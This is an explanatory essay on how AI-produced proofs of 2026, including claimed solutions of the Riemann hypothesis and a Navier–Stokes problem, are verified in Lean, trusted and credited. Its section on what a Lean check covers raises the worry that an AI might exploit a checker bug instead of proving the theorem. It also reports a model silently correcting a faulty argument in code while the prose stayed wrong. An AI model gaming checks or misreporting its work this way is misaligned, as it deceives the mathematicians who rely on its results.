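# How AI-produced results in mathematics and science are trusted, valued and credited

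## What counts as a result in mathematics, and what AI had done by the end of 2026

An AI-produced result is one whose main ideas or proof came from an AI system, even if people chose the problem, checked the answer or wrote the text. AI systems had solved no famous open problem in mathematics until 2026, when they solved several, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Researchers now disagree about whether AI-produced results deserve the same belief, admiration and reward as results that people find. The disagreement is sharpest in pure mathematics, where a career can rest on a handful of proofs and a computer can check a proof that nobody has read.

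### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, or from earlier theorems, and reaches the new statement by steps that each follow from what came before. Euclid's theorem, for instance, is that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list can contain every prime.

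Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines a conjecture as an idea that mathematicians believe to be true but have not yet proved. No amount of evidence turns a conjecture into a theorem. Computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion cases of the Riemann hypothesis, as Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), but this did not prove it, because it covers infinitely many. Mathematicians still spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A single counterexample, one case in which a conjecture fails, is enough to disprove it, and a disproof counts as a result just as a proof does.

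Mathematicians rarely write out every step. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede describe human proofs as often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions and containing small errors. Experts can usually fill the gaps, so the profession has long relied on them to decide which results to accept.

### From preprint to prize

A mathematician with a new proof usually first posts it on a public server as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet accepted. The mathematician also sends it to a journal, whose editors ask one or more specialists, called referees, whether the argument is right and whether the result is interesting enough to print. For a long paper this can take many months. Even after acceptance, other people still have to explain the proof, simplify it and fit it into the theory that the field uses, which can be called "digestion". In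 October 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka digested it within the month in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which presents the method for other specialists.

A theorem earns its author little money directly, but it builds a reputation that leads to posts. Goldberg, who works at Oxford between pure mathematics and computer science, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that the field judges doctoral students, young mathematicians and even older ones by their record of solving open problems. Her department gets many hundreds of applications for every faculty position and cannot interview all the applicants. Open problems help it choose among them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes solving one as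 the easiest way to show that one has done something both new and interesting, and a hiring committee can see this without following the proof. The mathematician David Bessis calls a profession that rewards its members in this way a theorem economy.

The highest honors in mathematics include a few prizes. The Fields Medal goes every four years to at most four mathematicians under 40. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 only one had a solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

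### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written in the program's own formal language. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote it, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Most of the 2026 results used Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013 and whose users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Formal proofs are hard to read, and someone can follow every step without understanding the argument. Goldberg compares an ordinary proof to walking directions that name the streets and turns, and a formal one to instructions that begin "Pick up your left foot. Move it six inches."

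### The results of 2026

Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, with help from an AI model, to count how many famous ones fell each year. From 2015 to 2025 it was about three a year, none of them with AI. In 2026 it was 13, all with AI. The count is rough, and it includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem at all, but the change is far too large for that to matter. These were the main events:

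- 20 May. One of OpenAI's internal models disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart, and he expected the number to grow only barely faster than n. The model's proof, as OpenAI (2026) announced, gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

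- The night of 19–20 July. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain measure of its local stretching, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Others had verified the counterexample by the next morning in London, as Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

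- 1 August. OpenAI released ten results on problems where the main question had not moved for at least a decade, among them new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Finding all ten solutions took computation worth roughly $2,000 at the company's own prices, by the account in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

- 8 September. About 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents, working together for 88 hours, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, feels only a smooth outside force, and still reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate of several million dollars for the computing. Who deserves the credit is in dispute.

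- 6 October. OpenAI published a much larger collection, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduces. It holds 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that the company gave the model, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. The company's claim for the 372 results is that they "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, in the words of Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), and that almost all came from one agent and one prompt.

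- 20 November. Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

- 24 November. OpenAI released a 111-page paper arguing that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, together with a formal proof that covers part of the argument. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 steps. The October method had brought that down to about n^(9/4), and the new paper's claim is that no method can do better. Many had conjectured an exponent of 2, which would make multiplying the tables almost as fast as writing them down, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*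 (2026).

### Four questions that used to have one answer

A mathematical result can be believed, understood, admired and rewarded, but for a long time there was little need to ask about these separately. Solving a hard problem also meant understanding it. A referee believed a proof because she had followed it, colleagues admired the person who had found it, and a job offer might come next. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that the field had never had to rank its goals because they were "aligned".

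The proof of the Riemann hypothesis separates all four. Belief came first, and it came quickly. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on his university's servers, and all of them finished without errors by 21 November, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

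*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that three days after the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it is a working draft and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it does not itself prove. The difficulty of understanding the proof may be temporary, since Alpöge expects the argument to shrink enormously and a shortened formal proof appeared within days.

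Opinion is split on whether the proof deserves admiration. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement", but he credits the decisive idea to Claude, so it is not obvious which part of the achievement they were congratulating him for. De Toffoli and Duede call the triumph empty in their title. The Clay Institute calls the proof historic but is withholding its $1 million prize for now. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), a computer check alone does not meet the prize rules, and mathematicians must first understand the proof and broadly accept it.

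The unit distance result shows nearly the reverse pattern. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In that paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes". Noga Alon of Princeton called the solution "an outstanding achievement". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it was the first AI proof that math's top journal would probably have published if people had done the work alone. But the paper presenting the proof lists OpenAI as its author, with no human co-authors, as Computational Complexity (2026) points out, so no person receives the usual professional reward. That reward would have been large. According to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, any one of three AI results from the months before the July congress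 would, a little earlier, have won a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

People can also disagree about the same question. Goldberg grants that anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample, which is a few lines long, but says it "doesn't really teach us anything". Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Scientific American that it was "only a happy story", because a group of leading mathematicians had gathered on a blog, worked out why the conjecture fails and found the answer fascinating. Goldberg may be talking about the formula, which explains very little by itself, and Vakil about the explanation that people added afterwards.

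### Whether the origin of a theorem matters

Some mathematicians hold that a theorem's worth does not depend on how, by whom or with what tools it was proved. "I just want to know the truth," the doctoral student Denisse Escobar Parra told Scientific American. There is a good case for this view. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof would remove that assumption from all of them, wherever the proof came from. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto offers a similar thought experiment, retold by Understanding AI, about a library that holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides to explain them. Litt thinks mathematicians would be overjoyed to use it and would start asking questions at once. Much depends on the guides, though, and Alpöge's archive contains no comments, according to Maier.

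Others also value how people get to a result. The mathematician Zhiwei Yun says he cares about "the journey" as well as the end results, and that AI is destroying his journey. Michael Harris of Columbia University says that mathematics "is about human flourishing". De Toffoli and Duede are often on the same side, but for a different reason. They think a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from. A machine could in principle write such a proof, which would answer their objection but not Yun's. The unit distance proof already comes close. Alon found its use of number theory "elegant and clever" and other mathematicians have explained it, so if a mathematician still feels a loss, the reason is probably not a lack of explanation.

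## When to trust a proof that no person has checked

Trusting a result means relying on it without checking it personally. Mathematicians do this constantly. A number theorist who builds on someone else's theorem has often read only the statement and a sketch of the proof. For the rest, she relies on the author's care, the referees, and the fact that nobody has found a mistake since.

Reputation also affects whether people trust a proof, sometimes more than it should. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin considered checking it in Lean, but he told Quanta Magazine (2021) he worried that he would spend two years on it and that people would then reply, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". Before starting, he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who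 published Scholze's statement on his blog Xena, had already lost this sort of trust. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalls realizing nine years ago that he "no longer trusted many human mathematicians when it comes to technical details", which led him to take up Lean.

Almost everyone in mathematics relies on proofs they have not checked. A machine's proof raises the question of how its risk of error compares with the risks people already accept. Mathematicians have faced that question twice before.

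### The four-color theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. They supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. They then listed nearly two thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one can shrink it, color the smaller map with four colors, and turn the result into a four-coloring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colors would therefore need only four, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five.

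Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the proof by hand. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes Haken telling the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1978 that the machine could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what a proof is. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from start to finish. One step of Appel and Haken's proof was a report that a machine had run a program and produced a certain output. Anyone who believes that report has to trust the hardware and software, much as a physicist has to trust an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment. He also imagined a community of Martians in which a brilliant mathematician, Simon, gives ordinary proofs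 for years and then begins to justify some results only by saying that he has verified them. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have independent evidence that computers are reliable.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that experience can either justify a belief or only give us access to the reasoning that justifies it. A student needs her eyes to read a proof on a blackboard, but the look of the chalk is not among her reasons for believing the theorem. Burge thought a computer's output could work the same way. In his view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and this entitlement does not come from experience. A belief justified in this way can be a priori, meaning its justification does not depend on experience,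 and still be wrong.

In practice, Tymoczko and Burge would usually both want the machine tested. Tymoczko wanted evidence that it was reliable, while Burge required that evidence only once someone had a reason for doubt, which there usually is because most large programs have had bugs. Some doubts about the four-color proof concerned the section meant for human readers. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof and soon gave up, partly because that section was so complicated. They wrote a shorter proof, which also used a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

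### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of hundreds of pages of text and a very large computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the calculations and were too exhausted to continue. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

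Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so he organized a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The referees had been unable to get through the mass of routine detail, which a computer could check.

In both cases, as Gamburd stresses, people had devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. An expert who understood the strategy had some reason, independent of the computation, to expect the theorem to hold. Readers of an AI-produced proof may have no such reason, so they have to rely more on the check.

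### What a Lean check covers

AI has made formal proofs much quicker to produce. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and Hales reports that its 13 million lines took 11 days. Announcements now often describe results as "checked in Lean". According to *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues with Terence Tao among its senior authors, the phrase means only that one particular formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries. To believe the theorem, a reader still has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the formal statement. To believe the accompanying paper as well, she has to trust that it matches the code.

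The kernel is the small program inside Lean that checks every step of a finished proof, so a bug in it could let a false proof through. For many years people found very few serious ones. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike in the number found in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

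Some people also worried that an AI told to produce a proof would exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not yet seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution against both problems is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

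Lean has three standard axioms: roughly, equivalent statements count as equal, one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one can treat related objects as a single object. An author can add more axioms, including false ones, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean will list everything a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch. For mathematicians trained in set theory who distrust Lean's foundations, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a system like Lean's, and how to translate that system back into set theory extended with some very large infinite sets.

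A person needs to check the definitions and the statement, and this can be the hardest part. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

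Two lines are easy to read, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. That is decent evidence, since a mistake in such delicate definitions would probably make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove.

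Sometimes the code is about a different theorem. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October collection that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code never states the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers.

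A paper's argument can differ from the one Lean checked, even when the theorem is the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

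### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September is a good test of both problems, the choice of statement and the match with the prose. Under the official description of the prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000 and the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) hosts, a proof of any one of four statements is enough. Statements (A) and (B) say that, with no outside force, a flow that starts smooth has a solution that stays smooth forever. (A) concerns unlimited space, and (B) concerns space that repeats periodically. Statements (C) and (D) say that a smooth solution can fail to exist, and they allow an outside force. The two pairs are therefore not opposites. Smooth solutions might always exist without an outside force but fail to exist under a carefully chosen one, in which case (A) and (C) would both be true.

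OpenAI's proof of (C) uses a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof unambiguously meets the Clay Institute's wording, but that most experts had been thinking of the problem without a force. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him. The forced version is defensible because some force acts on every real fluid, but the force in this proof is unlike anything in nature. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the method cannot work without such a contrived force.

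For two months it was possible that the equations break down only under a force, until Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a result on 20 November that ruled this out. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as one of the routes that experts had expected, and adds that the paper is readable but still needs proper writing up. The new theorem also covers the forced case, because a force of zero is still a smooth force. Both results came with Lean proofs, but a proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Someone who heard in September only that a computer had checked a solution of Navier–Stokes could easily have believed that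 the unforced case was already proved.

OpenAI's written proof from September runs to 166 pages, and its Lean version to 616,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they do not correspond. For example, one step in the paper controls a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is right and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that the written argument needs ordinary refereeing, as if the Lean proof did not exist.

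### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case, because it has no prose to compare with the code. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain well-known points and on the vertical line where the real part of its input is 1/2. The archive contains 175,187 files and, according to Maier, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, far too many for anyone to read in the first few days.

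Trust in this proof therefore rests almost entirely on the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded within hours that every file had compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The archive uses Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the bug that Trail of Bits had found, so it was important to run other checkers as well. By the next day several of them, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to write the proof, so confirmation by other people matters. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

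The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier describes that run as still unfinished the next morning. This discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already replayed and accepted every file in the archive.

The formal statement is unusually trustworthy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit this proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.

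Readers can also check the meaning in a second way. Maier notes that volunteers combined the proof with earlier work to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians have long known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. A reader can understand this without trusting anyone's definition of the zeta function, so a subtle error in that definition is very unlikely to have made the result meaningless.

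### Whether the machine's proof deserves more trust than the referee's

The case for trusting a checked machine proof more than a refereed human one has three premises:

1. If several independent checkers accept a formal proof, its formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms.
2. People can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
3. Referees miss serious errors in long proofs more often than the first two steps go wrong.

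If all three hold, it makes no difference to the conclusion who or what found the proof.

The first premise is strong. Checkers that implement the same logic could in principle share a mistake, but this is much less likely if one of them has itself been proved correct. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians know very little of what they use, since they have not studied most of it either. A proof checker is also an unusually good authority, because anyone can repeat its check exactly, which is not possible with a referee's review.

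Anyone who wants to check such a proof needs a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes, according to Xena. It would be healthier if people could check a company's proof without borrowing the company's hardware, as many did with the Riemann archive.

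The second premise holds for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had read carefully in a library they trust. It did not yet hold for the classification of finite simple groups in November, when people still had to read thousands of lines of definitions carefully. So readers should not trust all theorems equally just because they were "checked in Lean".

Good figures for the third premise are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. The referees of the Kepler proof could not finish checking it. On the day that Alpöge released his archive, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had found problems in it and written to Vakil about them, according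 to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The case shows how hard it is for a person to vouch for an argument that long, though it was not a failure of refereeing, because no journal had accepted the draft.

Human mathematics is more robust than its error rate would suggest, because a specialist who understands why a theorem is true can often repair a gap in its proof, and later users may notice if a theorem leads to nonsense. These advantages are greatest for short arguments that many people have read, and a one-page proof that a hundred specialists have followed doesn't need to be checked by a kernel. But for very long proofs of a well-vetted statement, the third premise is probably true, and the conclusion follows. That conclusion is only about whether to believe the theorem. Whether a proof that nobody can explain is enough for mathematics is a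 separate question.

### Fluent prose without a check

None of this helps with AI-written papers that have no formal proof. Terence Tao has pointed out that good writing used to signal competence and no longer does. A person needed years of training to write a convincing number theory paper, with the right terms and earlier theorems in the right places, and that training made elementary mistakes less likely. Editors and readers could therefore use the quality of the prose to decide whether a proof was worth their time. A language model can write such prose as easily for a false argument as for a true one.

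Readers of OpenAI's October collection also cannot rely on a particular mathematician's record, because the papers name only "OpenAI" as the author. More than half of the 722 papers came without Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of these because of a sign error, according to Xena. That count includes only errors found in the first five weeks, and the collection is too large for specialists to read quickly, so the true number may be higher. An unchecked paper of this kind is best treated as a promising conjecture with a suggested proof.

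Authors can now do much of the checking themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify a paper in Lean. If Mathlib already has the definitions a theorem needs, readers can fairly ask why an AI-written proof comes without a formal one. The author would still have to check that the paper and the code contain the same argument, because a model can correct a mistake in Lean without saying so and leave it in the paper.

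## What a proof gives beyond the truth of its theorem

Once several independent checkers have accepted a proof, there is little reason to doubt the theorem. Most mathematicians also want a proof to give them understanding, meaning a grasp of why the theorem is true. Knowing that it is true requires only good grounds for believing it, which a trustworthy report can supply, but understanding is closer to a skill. Someone who understands a theorem can explain it without reciting the proof, say what would go wrong if one of its assumptions were missing, and use its main idea on a different problem.

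Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, illustrates the difference with a childhood story in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found by experiment that taking gaps repeatedly for nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

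If a computer had certified this rule, he would have known it was true without knowing why n! appears. It appears because the gap (x + 1)^n − x^n equals n·x^(n−1) plus lower powers of x. Each round of taking gaps therefore lowers the top power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old exponent, and the product of those factors is n! after n rounds. Anyone who understands this can also work out that 5x³ + 2x ends up at 30, which the original rule does not cover.

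### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, a geometer who won a Fields Medal in 1982, treated understanding as the purpose of mathematics in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. According to Collas (2026), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems. Thurston thought they succeed if their work helps people think about mathematics more clearly, and he denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

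In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a later exchange, from two years before Thurston's death. An undergraduate asked online what a person could contribute to a subject made by people like Gauss and Euler. Thurston replied that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis says that many mathematicians agree in private, but that they need a Fields Medal to feel free to say so in public.

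Thurston's evidence came from watching how people behave. He thought the controversy over the four-color theorem arose because people who believed the theorem still wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. Tymoczko, by contrast, was concerned with what kind of evidence a computer provides. Thurston also noticed that people who are new to computers like to print things such as the first 10,000 primes, and then discover that they did not really want the list. This observation applies to people who study primes for their own sake, since an engineer who needs one particular prime may be happy with just the number.

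### Correct proofs of little value and valuable mistakes

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue for this attitude in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof, and epistemically valuable if it is well suited to the jobs that proofs do, and should do, in mathematicians' search for knowledge. They claim that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

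They give two reasons why correctness is not sufficient. First, the theorem has to be interesting, since a computer could forever derive correct theorems that are trivial or unconnected to the rest of mathematics. Second, the proof has to help people understand the subject. In their view, a correct proof that no mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing.

The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second goes too far. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves mention the reply that a theorem can help prove others even if nobody understands its proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example, since it established every theorem that assumes the hypothesis, even though nobody could yet explain the proof. Such a proof contributes to knowledge, though less than an intelligible one would.

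The claim that correctness is not necessary needs more care, because Weatherall and Wolfson concede that mathematicians could probably find some formal system for any proof they accept. They argue first that no particular system is compulsory. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel had shown that any such proof must use something beyond those axioms. Someone who accepted only formal proofs from those axioms would have to reject Gentzen's.

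They also give examples of famous mistakes that led to further work. In 1895 Henri Poincaré began a series of papers, full of errors, that founded algebraic topology, the study of shapes using algebra. He claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same count of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to ask whether a stronger condition would be enough. That question became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on it and its higher-dimensional versions led to three Fields Medals, including Thurston's, and a fourth that Perelman declined. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic failed when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it, and leading mathematicians spent decades trying to understand the contradiction.

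These examples show that a mistaken paper can be worth far more than a correct one. They do not quite show that a proof can do without correctness, since a failed proof is not a proof, as Weatherall and Wolfson admit. Poincaré's error also became fruitful only because he discovered it and asked a better question. The point applies to mathematical work as a whole rather than to individual proofs. Someone who ranked papers by the number of theorems they verify would put Poincaré's near the bottom, despite what it led to.

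### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reaches a similar view by asking what mathematicians want when they set out to solve open problems. His essay grew out of his July lecture to the International Congress. He begins with the simplest goal, solving as many problems as possible, and adds to it whenever he finds a way to meet the goal without getting what mathematicians wanted. He ends up with five stages:

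1. **Generation.** Someone finds a proof. If nothing else counted, mathematicians would be buried in false proofs of famous conjectures, which many already receive by email.
2. **Verification.** A person or a proof assistant confirms that the proof is right, but there may still be nobody who understands it.
3. **Exposition.** The authors explain the proof clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
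4. **Publication.** Editors and referees examine the result, and other mathematicians accept it and begin to use it in their own work.
5. **Absorption into standard theory.** Mathematicians state the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and put it in the textbooks. Tao calls this canonicalization.

The last stage is the slowest and, in Tao's opinion, the most valuable. Many practical applications become possible only after it. AI companies also depend on it, because their models learned from theories that generations of mathematicians had organized.

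Mathematicians could safely reward mainly the first stage because it usually led to the others. Tao thinks AI makes this unsafe, and he explains why with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of open problems someone had solved was a good measure of understanding as long as nobody could solve many without it. A company with a capable model can now try to raise that number without gaining the understanding.

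Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI in particular. The first is that generative models are optimized to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The second is that AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise. The first reason is weaker for formal proofs, because a proof assistant rarely accepts an incorrect proof. But it does not measure whether anyone has learned anything, so the problem returns at the third stage.

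Tao uses the term "proof indigestion" for what happens when proofs arrive faster than people can take them through the later stages. By August, dozens of AI-generated proofs had accumulated on a website devoted to Erdős's problems. In many cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would also regard a proof as incomplete if no person can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

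By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Alpöge released it three months later. This is an unusual use of "incomplete", since the formal proof has no missing steps. It makes sense if a proof is also meant to explain, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking the theorem is still in doubt.

### Traces of difficulty

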